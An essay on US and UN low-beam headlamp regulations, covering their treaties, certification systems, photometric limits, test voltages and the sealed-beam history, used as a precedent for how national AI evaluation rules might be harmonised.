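# US and UN Headlamp Rules as a Precedent for National AI Evaluation Rules

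## Headlamp rules, AI evaluation rules and the ways to join separate rules

Drivers use a headlamp's low beam when other vehicles are near. In the United States, the requirements for that beam are set by FMVSS 108, a federal standard that dates from the late 1960s. The European Union, Japan and dozens of other countries use regulations that governments write together at a United Nations forum in Geneva. Both sets of rules are meant to promote road safety, but they have required different beams for decades, so a manufacturer that sells cars in both markets cannot assume that one lamp will meet both sets of rules.

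Governments have started to write rules about testing advanced AI models, and those rules also differ from place to place. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised tests would cut companies' costs and make it easier for them to work across borders, even if the tests were mandatory in one country and voluntary in another. Headlamps seem to be a discouraging precedent, because two rich jurisdictions regulated the same equipment for the same stated purpose and kept separate rules. Whether AI evaluation is likely to go the same way depends on what kept the headlamp rules apart, and so on how the lamps and the rules work.

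### Seeing far without dazzling others

A driver at night needs light a long way down the road, to see a pedestrian or a parked car in time to react. The same light dazzles an oncoming driver, and it reaches the driver in front through the mirrors. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) describes headlamp design as a trade-off between long-distance visibility and glare. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US agency that writes and enforces federal vehicle safety standards.)

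The traditional answer is to give the car two beams. The high beam lights both the near and the far road and suits an otherwise empty road. The low beam puts plenty of light close to the car and much less where other drivers' eyes are likely to be. Regulators shape the low beam by setting a minimum intensity in some directions and a maximum in others. The cutoff is the boundary between the bright area below and the dim area above.

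Physics does not determine the right balance between visibility and glare, and crash statistics are not much help either. NHTSA admits that a late-night crash may come from poor visibility or from a tired driver, and that investigators usually cannot tell how much glare there was at the time. Experiments show that glare shortens the distance at which people see things and slows their reactions, but it is much harder to estimate how many crashes this causes. Two competent regulators could therefore choose different beams in good faith, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

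### The institutions and the two agreements

NHTSA, part of the US Department of Transportation, enforces more than 60 vehicle safety standards, including FMVSS 108. Its counterpart in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), is a meeting of governments. According to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), the UN's guide to the forum, any UN member state may take part. WP.29 meets three times a year and leaves the technical work to six working parties, including GRE, which handles lighting.

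Industry experts were drafting lighting rules in Geneva well before GRE existed. In Driving Vision News' *The Evolution of Lighting Regulations Worldwide* (2019), Geoffrey Draper, then president of the international lighting experts' group GTB, recounts that GTB had been working since 1952 and had drafted all the UN lighting regulations that existed when GRE first met in 1977. GTB still did most of the drafting until 2014. GRE then began to set up its own informal working groups because GTB could not represent everyone with a stake in the rules.

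The United States has a seat on the committee that coordinates WP.29's work, but it has joined only one of the two treaties on new vehicles that the forum administers.

That treaty is the 1958 agreement. A country that joins chooses which UN Regulations to apply, and it may choose none. For each regulation it does apply, it must accept approvals issued by other participating countries. The revised text (United Nations, 2016) bars countries from requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking. A country may keep its own rule as well, so long as it lets in products with a UN approval, and it may stop applying a regulation with a year's notice. New regulations need a four-fifths majority of the countries present and voting, and they fail if more than a fifth of all parties then object within six months. If a regulation passes, countries that objected do not have to apply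 it. In 2019 the agreement had 56 parties and 149 regulations. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the EU replaced more than 50 of its own directives with the corresponding UN Regulations.

The 1998 agreement produces common rules but does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals. Its parties write global technical regulations, which contain performance requirements and test procedures, and each country decides how to check that products comply. A single vote against a proposal defeats it. If a proposal passes, no country has to adopt it. Countries that voted in favour must start their normal domestic process for adopting the rule, but that process can end in a refusal. In 2019 this agreement had 38 parties and 20 regulations. The 1958 agreement's total of 149 is probably higher partly because that agreement is forty years older,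 but the unanimity requirement may also have slowed work under the 1998 agreement.

The United States was the first country to sign the 1998 agreement. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2000), NHTSA gave two historical reasons for staying out of the 1958 agreement. The forum had been mainly a place for Europeans to write common European rules, which made it impractical for developing American ones, and NHTSA's enforcement procedures were incompatible with the duty to recognise other countries' approvals. The parties amended the 1958 agreement in 1995 to make joining easier, but the US government wanted further changes and eventually chose a new, parallel treaty. In the same statement, NHTSA defended each country's right to decide whether a global rule suits it, arguing that traffic, vehicles and drivers vary from country to country.

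The two-track arrangement is still in use. For automated driving systems, the agenda of WP.29's June 2026 session had both a UN Regulation for the parties to the 1958 agreement and a global technical regulation for the parties to the 1998 agreement.

### Self-certification and type approval

NHTSA's second reason needs some unpacking, because it concerns who vouches for a lamp and when.

In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that a headlamp meets FMVSS 108. It can run the tests in the standard, but NHTSA (2020) also accepts simulations or engineering analysis, provided the company takes reasonable care. The company then marks the lamp with the letters "DOT" and sells it. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* section prohibits anyone from issuing a certificate that reasonable care would have shown to be false or misleading. No official checks the lamp before it goes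 on sale. In a letter on FMVSS 108, NHTSA wrote that it "does not provide approval of motor vehicles or motor vehicle equipment". Instead, it usually buys certified products on the open market and tests them itself.

Under type approval, a government must approve a type of lamp before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer submits the lamp to the approval authority of one country, say the Netherlands. A technical service, which is a laboratory the authority has designated, tests it against the UN Regulation. The authority also checks that the factory has adequate arrangements to make every later lamp match the approved one. It then grants the approval, and the lamp carries a mark with the letter E and the country's number, which is 4 for the Netherlands. If officials in Spain later find E4 lamps that fail the regulation, they report this to the Dutch authority, which normally has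 three months to get the fault corrected or withdraw the approval. Spain may ban the lamps in the meantime.

The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, describes the American system as "trust but verify" and the UN system as "verify but trust". The council has an interest in making the American system look good, but its slogan correctly describes the order of trust and verification in each system.

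The choice of system also affects how a test can be designed. American manufacturers certify their own products and are responsible for the result, so they need to know in advance exactly what counts as a pass. A federal appeals court held in 1972 that compliance must be measured objectively, without "recourse to any subjective determination". A type-approval test can rely more on the judgement of the engineer who carries it out. NHTSA considered using the UN's public-road test in its 2022 rule on adaptive headlamps, but rejected it because the pass criteria were not objective enough for an American standard.

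If each side tried to accept the other's paperwork, a Dutch official who received a DOT-marked lamp would have only the manufacturer's word that it complies. No American authority has examined the lamp or promised to withdraw an approval if it turns out to be faulty. NHTSA would have to treat the foreign certificate for an E4 lamp as proof of compliance, even though it enforces its own standard entirely by testing products itself.

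People in the industry disagree about whether this bars the United States from the 1958 agreement. VDA's *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, from the German carmakers' association, calls the two systems incompatible and concludes that the US cannot join. The UN guide takes the opposite view, as does OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a set of questions and answers from the world federation of vehicle makers. OICA says an American company could still certify its own products, but to a UN Regulation, and show an approval certificate if asked for proof. The US government could also issue approvals for companies that want to export. The treaty's text supports the second view, since its first article names self-certification as an alternative procedure. The obstacle is therefore mostly on the American side, because to join and apply the headlamp regulation, the United States would have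 to allow UN-approved lamps on its roads whether or not they met FMVSS 108.

### One lamp, two countries

There are several ways to join separate rules, and people often mix up their names. An imaginary lamp helps to keep them apart.

A manufacturer sells headlamps in two countries, North and South. Both regulate one spot in the low beam, slightly above the horizontal, where light helps drivers read overhead signs but also bothers oncoming drivers. North requires at least 300 candela there (the candela is the unit of light intensity in a given direction), and South allows at most 200. No lamp can meet both rules, so the manufacturer makes a different one for each country. If South's limit were 400, the rules would still differ, but a lamp of 350 candela would meet both and nobody would need a treaty.

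**Harmonisation** means that North and South adopt the same requirement, such as 250 candela with some tolerance, so one lamp serves both. In a real example, a 2026 Australian Government design rule adopts the text of UN Regulation 149, which covers headlamps, with small edits such as replacing "technical service" with "Testing Facility". Sharing a text does not settle who checks the lamp, so the manufacturer may still have to prove the same thing twice.

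**Mutual recognition** means that each country keeps its own number but admits lamps that meet the other's. Both kinds of lamp are then used in both countries, and drivers in South have to tolerate North's brighter beam. A more modest version covers only test results, so North trusts a measurement from South's laboratory but still holds the lamp to 300 candela. In trade negotiations, the phrase usually means accepting a product built to a different rule. This demands much more of a regulator than the 1958 agreement does, which uses the phrase for recognising approvals under a regulation its parties already share.

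Under **unilateral acceptance**, South admits lamps built to North's rule and asks for nothing in return. A small country that imports most of its cars might find this worthwhile.

**Functional equivalence** is a finding that a foreign rule gives at least as much safety as the domestic one, which a regulator may want before accepting the foreign rule. World Trade Organization members must give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent, but only if they are satisfied that those rules achieve the members' own objectives. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Procedures* (1998) sets out how the agency decides. The agency compares the safety benefits of products built to each standard, using real-world data where they exist and compliance tests or new research otherwise. If the foreign standard is clearly better, NHTSA's policy is to raise the American one to match. If the two are about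 equal, it will consider allowing either or harmonising them. It rejects petitions that don't include a comparison of benefits.

That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the foreign product let in, and the burden is heavy for headlamps. During the consultation, Chrysler objected that it may be impossible to count the real-world benefits of standards meant to prevent crashes, and wanted NHTSA to compare how the equipment performs instead. Chrysler had a point, but its method would not help North and South much, because they could both measure 300 and 200 candela and still not easily tell which saves more lives.

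### What an AI evaluation rule can fix

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To learn whether a model could help a hacker, for example, testers might give it a program with a hidden flaw, tools for examining code and a fixed budget, then count how often it breaks in. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails with a bare instruction may succeed with better tools. Current evaluation techniques also often fail to predict how models perform in the real world, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts that the OECD article cites.

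An AI evaluation rule can specify which models need testing, for instance by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. It can also specify how the test runs, including the tasks and elicitation, and who does the testing, such as the developer, a government institute or an outside firm. Finally, it can specify what follows from the result, such as a published report, a notice to a regulator or a delay in release. FMVSS 108 settles all of these for headlamps, while an AI rule may settle one or two and leave the rest to the developer. Governments could also join some of these parts and keep the others separate. Two countries might run the same test but disagree about whether a model that does badly on it may go on sale, much as the parties to the 1998 agreement can share a test procedure and still certify cars in their own ways.

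## What the US and UN low-beam rules require

FMVSS 108 and UN Regulation 149 each set limits for more than a dozen spots and zones in the beam, compared with the one spot that the imaginary countries North and South disagreed about. The two rules are more similar than decades of separate lamps would suggest. They differ most in how much light may reach an oncoming driver.

### How a laboratory measures a beam

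A technician mounts the headlamp on a goniometer, a stand that turns it through precise angles, while a sensor at a known distance records the light. This gives an intensity in candela for each direction. Both rules give directions in degrees up or down from horizontal and left or right of straight ahead. In right-hand traffic, oncoming drivers are slightly up and to the left, and pedestrians on the near side of the road are slightly down and to the right. The UN regulation mirrors its limits for countries that drive on the left.

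Sivak and Flannagan (1993), in *Partial Harmonization of International Standards for Low-Beam Headlighting Patterns*, calculated that glare on a straight two-lane road is worst when two cars are about 90 metres apart. At that distance, the oncoming driver's eyes are a quarter of a degree above the horizontal and two degrees to the left. The right edge of the road 75 metres ahead is about half a degree below the horizontal. A low beam therefore has to go from very bright to quite dim within about a degree.

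Some of the numbers in the UN tables look odd because they were converted from lux, the unit of light falling on a surface. Older European rules set their limits in lux on a screen 25 metres from the lamp. Illumination falls with the square of the distance, so a lamp of 625 candela produces 1 lux on that screen, and the regulation still contains 625 and simple fractions of it.

### The limits compared

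The table compares six parts of the beam for right-hand traffic. The US figures are the limits NHTSA published in 1995 for cars with two headlamps. The UN figures are for the basic low beam in Regulation 149, as reproduced in the Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 103/00)* (2026). The two rules specify slightly different measurement angles, so the rows match only roughly.

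| Part of the beam | FMVSS 108 in 1995 (candela) | UN Regulation 149 (candela) |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming drivers, about 0.5° up and to the left | At most 1,000 | At most 350 at one point, 625 around it |
| Above oncoming drivers, 1° up and to the left | At most 700 | At most 625 |
| Right edge of the road, about 0.5° down | 10,000 to 20,000 | At least 12,100 |
| Road nearer the car, right of centre | At least 15,000 (1.5° down) | At least 10,100 (0.86° down) |
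| Overhead signs, 2° up | At least 135 at one point | At least 375 in total over three points |
| Overhead signs, 4° up | At least 64 at each of two points | At least 190 in total over three points |

The widest gap is in the first row. Dorleans (1997), in *World Harmonization and Procedures for Lighting and Signaling Products*, wrote that every European limit above the horizon was lower than elsewhere because Europeans do not accept being dazzled. Comparing 1,000 candela with 350 overstates the gap, because the 350 limit applies only at a single point 3.4 degrees to the left. In the direction where Sivak and Flannagan put the worst glare, the UN limit is 625. The UN figures are also for lamps submitted for approval. When inspectors later sample production lamps, the regulation tolerates an extra 170 candela at the 350-candela point and a 20 per cent deviation elsewhere.

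UN lamps also have a sharper cutoff. The regulation prescribes its shape, which is flat on the oncoming side with a raised shoulder on the other side, where the light can reach further along the edge of the road. To measure sharpness, the laboratory scans upwards through the flat part and compares the light at each height with the light a tenth of a degree higher:

G = log E(β) − log E(β + 0.1°)

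Here E is the illumination on the screen and β is the height in degrees. G must be between 0.13 and 0.40, which means that the light must fall by about 26 to 60 per cent over a tenth of a degree, so the edge can be neither blurred nor very hard. The laboratory then tilts the lamp until the cutoff is 0.57 degrees below the horizontal, a slope of 1 per cent. If the lamp is 75 centimetres above the ground, the flat part of the cutoff meets the road 75 metres ahead.

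The American table of 1995 did not specify the shape or sharpness of a cutoff. It only limited the intensity at certain points, so a beam that faded gradually could comply. NHTSA later added cutoff requirements for lamps that mechanics aim by eye. Dorleans links the European cutoff to aiming as well, since European mechanics had been aiming headlamps by eye for 70 years and a sharp line is easier to position against a mark.

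### Light for overhead signs

Drivers need some headlamp light above the horizontal to read many road signs at night. These signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends the light back towards the car it came from.

FMVSS 108 set only maximum limits on low-beam light above horizontal until January 1993, when NHTSA added minimums. These are 64 candela at 4 degrees up, 135 at 2 degrees up, 200 at 1.5 degrees up and 500 at 0.5 degrees up, with the last two slightly to the right. Nobody petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the changes, but Ford pointed out several drafting errors. NHTSA published a corrected text in February 1995 and also deleted older limits that no longer applied to new vehicles.

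The current UN regulation has very similar sign minima. It uses the same two heights, 2 and 4 degrees, and three of its six measuring points are also in the American table. The main difference is that it sets a minimum for the total light at three points instead of for each point. Three times the American minimum of 64 is 192, almost exactly the UN total of 190, and three times 135 is 405, a little above the UN total of 375. The UN rule also lets the manufacturer switch on the car's small position lamps to help reach the totals.

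### Can one lamp meet both?

On paper, one lamp can meet both the US and UN low-beam rules. At the right edge of the road, it needs between 12,100 and 20,000 candela. A lamp that meets the UN limit on light reaching oncoming drivers is also well within the US limit. The minimum intensities for lighting signs are well below the UN maximum of 625 candela.

The two rules are hardest to meet together on the left, just below the horizontal. The American table allowed at most 3,000 candela at half a degree down. Regulation 149 requires at least 5,000 candela about a third of a degree lower, so the intensity has to fall by at least 40 per cent from the lower point to the upper one. A lamp with a UN cutoff can do this, because even the least sharp cutoff allowed reduces the intensity by a quarter over a tenth of a degree.

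A lamp designed for only one market may not meet the other's rules. A company that sells only in the United States can use the looser US glare limit to put more light down the road, but its lamp will then fail the UN test. A lamp made only for Europe can fall short of the 15,000 candela that the US table required closer to the car.

Comparisons to the nearest candela are of little use because NHTSA allows testers to re-aim the lamp by a quarter of a degree in any direction at each test point. If the light kept falling at the UN's minimum rate, it would drop by about half over that quarter of a degree.

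### The same lamp at different voltages

The readings also depend on the test voltage, because a halogen bulb gets much brighter as the voltage rises. In 1993 the American standard specified 12.8 volts. Under the European standard, the laboratory adjusted the voltage until the bulb gave 750 lumens, a measure of its total light in all directions, which usually took about 12 volts. Sivak and Flannagan multiplied readings at 12.8 volts by 0.81 to estimate what a European laboratory would have measured.

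Suppose a halogen lamp in an American laboratory gives 10,500 candela at the right edge of the road and 300 candela towards oncoming drivers. It passes the American limits, which are at least 10,000 at the road edge and at most 1,000 towards oncoming drivers. It would also have passed the European limits at the time, which were at least 7,500 and at most 250. In the European test the lamp would have given 0.81 times as much light, or 8,505 candela at the road edge and 243 towards oncoming drivers. Comparing the American measurement of 300 candela directly with the European limit of 250 would wrongly suggest that the lamp fails on glare.

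A lamp can also appear to meet a European minimum on its American data sheet but fail the European test. A lamp listed at 9,000 candela at the road edge would have measured 7,290 at the European test voltage, below the minimum of 7,500. Anyone who compared the printed limits without correcting for voltage would have thought Europe stricter about glare than it was, and more lenient about visibility.

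The UN test is now the brighter one, because under the text of Regulation 149 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, most halogen headlamp bulbs run at their reference output for 13.2 volts. The UN limits are also higher than in 1993, but much of the increase only reflects the brighter test. The Michigan correction factors imply that a halogen lamp gives roughly 11 to 16 per cent more light at 13.2 volts than at 12.8. At 12.8 volts, today's limit of 350 candela would be equivalent to about 300 to 315, and the 1993 limit of 250 to about 310. The minimum at the right edge of the road did become stricter, by perhaps 12 to 18 per cent after the same correction. The example lamp would therefore be borderline today. It would give 330 to 350 candela towards oncoming drivers, just within the limit, and 11,600 to 12,200 at the road edge, where the minimum is 12,100.

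Voltage matters less for lamps whose electronics control the light source, such as many LED headlamps. Under the UN text that the Australian Government adopted, the laboratory runs these lamps as the manufacturer specifies.

Sivak, Flannagan and Miyokawa (1999), in *Recommended Test Voltage for Worldwide Harmonized Headlamp Photometric Specifications*, sought a common test voltage by writing to 364 lighting experts, 120 of whom replied. The most common answer was 12.8 volts in North America and 12 in Europe, matching each region's existing test. Asian experts, nearly all of them Japanese, also chose 12 most often, although the Japanese standard had specified 12.8 in 1993. But none of these choices had a majority. In North America, only 29 per cent chose 12.8, while 46 per cent wanted a voltage between 13 and 13.5.

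The researchers also collected the few published voltage measurements from real cars. They concluded that the average in normal driving was probably between 13.0 and 13.2 volts, with most cars within about a volt of the average. A volt either way changes a halogen lamp's output by about a quarter, so two cars with identical headlamps could differ more in light output than the American and European tests did. They recommended 12.8 volts, partly because North America already used it, with 13.2 as their second choice. The UN regulation now uses 13.2.

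### Looking for common test points

Sivak and Flannagan looked for a few test points that the United States, Europe and Japan could all add to their rules. A Japanese body that works on international car standards commissioned the study, GTB advised on it, and carmakers' associations and a lamp manufacturer provided additional funding. The sponsors wanted about three points, preferably existing ones. Sivak and Flannagan said openly that they were aiming for a proposal that regulators might accept, which would not necessarily lead to better headlamps.

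They began by surveying experts in lighting and vision, and 119 replied. Each expert divided 160 points among 16 things a low beam has to do. On all three continents, lighting the right side of the road and limiting glare for oncoming drivers ranked in the top three. The published totals imply that Europeans gave glare about 24 points and North Americans about 21. That difference is surprisingly small if the two regions have opposite philosophies.

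The experts disagreed much more when they had to name a limit. For light towards oncoming drivers, the median answer in North America was 1,000 candela, the same as the American limit. In Europe it was 500, or about 617 after correcting for voltage. Sivak and Flannagan suspected that the experts' answers already took current lamps and technology into account.

The second source of evidence was a set of measurements from 150 production lamps, 43 for the American market, 37 for Europe and 70 for Japan. The sample was not random, and some of the data were up to ten years old. All 43 American lamps and 68 per cent of the European ones exceeded the European maximum in the zone above the cutoff. The lamps did not follow either rule closely: 97 per cent of the European lamps and 58 per cent of the American ones missed at least one limit in their own standard. Those failure rates are probably too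 high, because the lamps were not re-aimed as the American rule allows and some values were estimated from nearby measurements.

The third source was research on what drivers can see. A driver at 100 km/h who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs about 130 metres to stop on a dry road. If a dark, low-contrast object is assumed to need 33 lux to be visible in time, each of the two lamps must produce 33 × 130² ÷ 2, or about 280,000 candela. Allowing for light lost in the windscreen raises this to 330,000.

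That is far more than any low beam produces. The authors put the desirable level at more than ten times current practice. At the right edge of the road, it is more than twenty times the output of the typical American lamp in their sample. It even exceeds the 215,000 candela that Regulation 149 permits for a high beam. Signs also need more light than the rules allow. The authors calculated that a sign beside the road 150 metres away needs 6,600 candela, in a direction where the American maximum was 2,700.

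The research on glare was much less definite. The researchers used a model that predicts how uncomfortable a light will seem, but its result depends on how well the driver's eyes have adapted to the dark. Under plausible assumptions, the maximum tolerable intensity ranged from 810 to 2,478 candela per lamp. They chose 1,000 candela and admitted they were "not on solid ground".

A fixed beam cannot provide 330,000 candela just below the horizontal and only 1,000 just above it, so the final proposal, which had four points, relied mostly on existing lamps.

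| Purpose | Direction | Limit at 12.8 volts (candela) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing targets on the right | 0.5° down, 1.25° right | At least 10,000 |
| Seeing targets on the left | 0.5° down, 3.5° left | At least 1,350 |
| Limiting glare for oncoming drivers | 0.5° up, 1.5° left | 280 to 750 |
| Seeing obstacles in the middle of the lane | 0.75° down, straight ahead | At least 4,600, but no more than at the first point |

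The paper first sets the glare limit at 750 candela, between the American limit of 1,000 and the European limit of about 550 at the same voltage. It then compares the brightness of existing lamps at the two roadside points with their brightness in the glare direction. From this comparison, it chooses ratios of 13 for the right side and 1.8 for the left, which give 10,000 and 1,350 candela after rounding.

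Sivak and Flannagan thought the United States and Europe would need only modest changes to adopt these points. After correcting for voltage, they did not think the two standards were very different. Lighting experts later used the study when they tried to agree on a single worldwide beam.

### Which beam is safer?

Sivak and Flannagan wrote that each beam does better in some traffic conditions and that neither appears better overall. They relied on a 1973 Swedish comparison of European halogen lamps with American sealed-beam lamps and on a 1977 Michigan report, not on tests of their own. Dorleans reached a compatible view in 1997, calling the case for making exporters pay for duplicate tooling unconvincing. These judgements concern tungsten and halogen lamps, so they are weak evidence about modern LED beams.

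The 150 lamps help explain why the contest was so close. At the right edge of the road, the median American lamp gave 11,175 candela, 40 per cent more than the median European lamp's 7,956. Because light weakens with the square of the distance, a lamp that is 40 per cent brighter lights an object equally well only about 18 per cent further away. Towards oncoming drivers, the median American lamp gave 779 candela, two and a half times the European lamp's 313. In the study's model, this difference makes the glare worse by about 0.8 of a point on a nine-point discomfort scale.

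So the American driver could see somewhat further, but oncoming drivers were somewhat less comfortable. Which effect matters more depends on the traffic, because the extra light has no drawback on an empty road, but on a busy two-lane road every driver who gains from it also has to face it from oncoming cars.

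## How the rules diverged, and whether safety was the reason

Neither the American nor the European beam was clearly safer, so comparing them does not explain why the United States and Europe kept separate rules for so long. The history of the lamps explains more. For decades, American rules fixed a headlamp's construction, size and shape, while European rules left size and shape to the manufacturer. American officials gave safety as their reason, but some people in the lighting industry suspect that such rules were meant to protect markets.

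### The states agree on one lamp

American states regulated headlamps decades before the federal government did. Massachusetts had a headlamp law in 1915, and several other states had laws against glare by the end of that year. *The Sealed-beam Headlight and North American Citroëns*, an enthusiast's history by Dubuque that draws on old newspapers, reports that these laws sometimes conflicted. Drivers apparently got citations just for crossing a state line, and manufacturers made some parts to suit one state's law, so the parts were not interchangeable.

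State officials tried to sort this out among themselves. An early circular from the Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, covers a conference of eastern motor-vehicle administrators, a uniform list of approved headlamp devices and suggested wording for a state lighting law. In 1933 officials founded the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators. It held regular meetings of state regulators, carmakers, lamp makers and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which writes industry standards.

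Night driving was a serious safety problem. Meese reports in *Sealed Beam Case* that night-time deaths rose from 35 per cent of all car deaths in 1920 to 56 per cent in 1933, although only 20 per cent of driving took place at night. On those figures, a mile driven at night in 1933 was about five times as deadly as a mile driven by day.

The lamps of the period were also unreliable. According to NHTSA's *Glare from Headlamps and other Front Mounted Lamps*, there were so many different lenses, reflectors and bulbs that service stations often lacked the right replacement. The sealed beam solved this by putting the lens, reflector and filament into one closed glass unit, which the owner replaced whole when the filament failed. In 1939 the administrators' association voted for a single 7-inch round lamp as the national standard, though NHTSA dates the states' agreement to about 1937. New American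 cars had the lamp from the 1940 model year.

The industry adopted the lamp by consensus, and some states wrote it into law over the next several years. Many accounts say the law required it from 1940, but Dubuque could not find any law that immediately followed the vote. Old Cars Weekly's *Q&A 2020 No. 1* (2020) also points out that the federal government was not involved.

This kind of agreement depended on every state going along with it, which became a problem in 1957. The association had approved a second system with four smaller lamps, each 5¾ inches across. Two of the four lamps produced only a high beam, so their designers no longer had to fit both beams into one lens. A handful of states were slow to allow the new system, so carmakers that wanted to use it had to offer two front ends. According to Curbside Classic's *Curbside Face Off*, Chrysler apparently kept the same fenders,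 with an opening tall enough for one large lamp and wide enough for two small ones, and swapped the surrounds. All the states seem to have allowed four lamps by the 1958 model year.

### Federal law takes over

Congress gave the federal government authority over vehicle safety in 1966, and FMVSS 108 took effect on 1 January 1968. NHTSA based it largely on SAE standards and allowed only the two round sealed-beam systems already in use. The standard made an industry consensus legally binding six years after European companies introduced a better bulb.

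The federal law also stopped individual states from blocking new lamps. Where a federal standard exists, any state standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical to it, as NHTSA's *Replaceable Light Source Information Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1995) explains. A carmaker with a new lamp now needed one federal amendment instead of permission from every state.

The federal government's power to override state rules, which is also at issue for state AI laws, has limits. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Tofany* (1969), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let a Vermont lighting requirement stand because it covered an aspect of performance that the federal standards did not. States also kept control over how people use and maintain their cars. For example, they still decide how close an oncoming car may get before a driver must switch off the high beams.

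### Europe standardises the bulb

Europe's rules did not prescribe a headlamp's size or shape, and carmakers there used rectangular lamps from about 1960. In 1962 a group of European manufacturers introduced the H1, the first halogen bulb for headlamps. In a halogen bulb, a chemical cycle returns evaporated tungsten to the filament, so the filament can run hotter and give more light for the same power.

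European regulators standardised the bulb and left carmakers free to design the lamp around it. The UN had a regulation for headlamp bulbs, and others for lamps that used particular halogen types, including the H1. Dubuque therefore goes too far in writing that the European rules regulated performance and did not mandate any specific hardware.

NHTSA told one correspondent that a halogen bulb was legal in the United States if the headlamp was otherwise legal. A European headlamp with a removable H1 bulb was illegal because it was neither sealed nor the right size.

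The American limit on high beams also left little room for the extra light. Until 1978 each lamp could produce at most 37,500 candela straight ahead. NHTSA then doubled the limit to 75,000, but carmakers had to switch to halogen to use the increase. Lamp makers put halogen bulbs inside sealed beams. These lamps were available on many 1979 models, according to the engineering paper *Halogen Sealed Beam Headlamps*. At first they were generally no brighter than the old ones. NHTSA reports that carmakers mainly wanted to save energy, since the halogen lamps used about a third less. By about 1985 most new American vehicles had them.

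### How a design rule blocks later designs

A performance rule sets the result a product must achieve, while a design rule specifies the product itself. Congress wanted performance rules. A Senate committee compared them to a building code that specifies how much load a wall must carry but lets the builder choose the materials. FMVSS 108 combined performance and design rules for headlamps by setting intensity limits and fixing the lamp's dimensions.

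In late 1972, General Motors asked NHTSA to allow a rectangular lamp it had developed and to drop all dimensional requirements. NHTSA replied that it had no evidence that round lamps were better than rectangular ones with the same light output. But it worried that drivers would struggle to find spares if lamps came in many sizes, so it allowed only General Motors' size, about 6½ by 4 inches.

Chrysler sued for more freedom in headlamp design, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with NHTSA in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1975). The court accepted that small shops could stock every type of lamp only if there were few types. It also thought headlamps were unusual because drivers often keep going after losing one, whereas most other dangerous failures make them stop. It therefore treated a standard size as part of a headlamp's performance. The judges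 admitted that there was "room for doubt" about this, and they were right to, because by the same reasoning almost any design rule that helps with repairs could count as a performance rule.

The case also shows how a design rule becomes hard to change. A company has to develop a new lamp before it knows whether the lamp will be legal to sell. General Motors took that risk and got a head start, and Chrysler estimated that it would be two to four model years behind. Once a design is legal, factories buy tools to make it and shops stock spares, so both lose money if the rule changes.

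NHTSA expected this and tried to prevent it. It allowed the rectangular lamp only until September 1976, warned carmakers that they used it at their own risk, and said it would not treat their retooling costs as a material factor when it chose permanent dimensions. It hoped the world's car industry would agree on one size by late 1975. It also refused to consider other sizes during the trial, partly to avoid disrupting supplies of spare lamps. But by 1979 only a few American models still had round lamps, and General Motors' size remained one of the two rectangular sizes the standard allowed.

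Garage equipment also helped keep the old design in use. From 1955, American mechanics could aim a headlamp without switching it on, using a device that fitted against the lamp. According to a Federal Register notice (1996), FMVSS 108 required lamps to work with such devices because the American low beam was difficult to aim by eye. Since mechanics did not need a visible line to aim by, lamp makers had less reason to give the beam a sharp cutoff.

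The change to replaceable bulbs came in 1983, after Ford petitioned for it in 1981. Chrysler also petitioned for aerodynamic headlamps. Automotive Industries' *Aerodynamic Headlamps. Beam Into New Car Programs* reported that the new lamps could save more than 22 million gallons of petrol a year and bring American requirements closer to Europe's. NHTSA stopped regulating the lamps' dimensions and fixed the bulb's dimensions instead.

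That restriction was much smaller, but it worked the same way. The 1983 rule covered only cars with two lamps and one bulb in each. General Motors had to petition again before the Department of Transportation (1985) allowed four lamps, or two bulbs per lamp. Each new type of bulb also needed its own amendment. By the early 1990s there were five types, which the Federal Register traces to petitions from Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors.

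In 1993 NHTSA replaced this procedure with a register. A manufacturer now files the dimensions of a new bulb, and NHTSA checks that the filing is complete and that the bulb is not interchangeable with one already listed. The lamp must still meet the ordinary performance requirements. Drivers can still find the right spare, and a manufacturer with a new bulb no longer has to wait for an amendment to the standard.

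### Did the rule protect American industry?

Geoffrey Draper, writing for Driving Vision News, claims that national regulations used to focus on developing and protecting markets, with local conditions as the justification. As GTB's president, Draper knew the regulators well, but the claim is about national rules in general. Good evidence that it applies to the sealed-beam rule would be letters or minutes in which lamp makers asked officials to keep foreign products out, or exemptions for American companies. Knowing who gained from the rule would also help, although companies can profit from a rule that officials adopted for other reasons.

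The rule was a burden on foreign carmakers. NHTSA acknowledged in 1973 that several had needed to redesign the front of their cars to fit round lamps. For the Citroën DS, according to Dubuque, the French company Cibié made special housings for American sealed beams, the cars were shipped to the US with the housings empty, and Citroën's American operation bought lamps locally and installed them. American lamp makers therefore gained a sale from each of these imports. The industry also had plenty of influence over the requirements, since carmakers and lamp makers took part in the meetings that led to the 1939 vote, and NHTSA later adopted SAE's standards.

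Protectionism is unlikely to be why the states adopted the sealed-beam rule. The administrators voted for the sealed beam 23 years before the H1 appeared, when Americans bought very few imported cars, and the lamp was designed to address an urgent safety problem. Protectionism could explain why the rule lasted so long.

The later record does not fit the charge that the rule protected American carmakers from imports very well either. Foreign companies could make lamps to the American design. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA, Levin (1978) answers questions from the Japanese manufacturer Ichikoh about how to mark headlamps that it designed to an SAE standard. NHTSA also accepted Volkswagen's petition for a new bulb. General Motors, Chrysler and Ford pushed hardest for looser rules.

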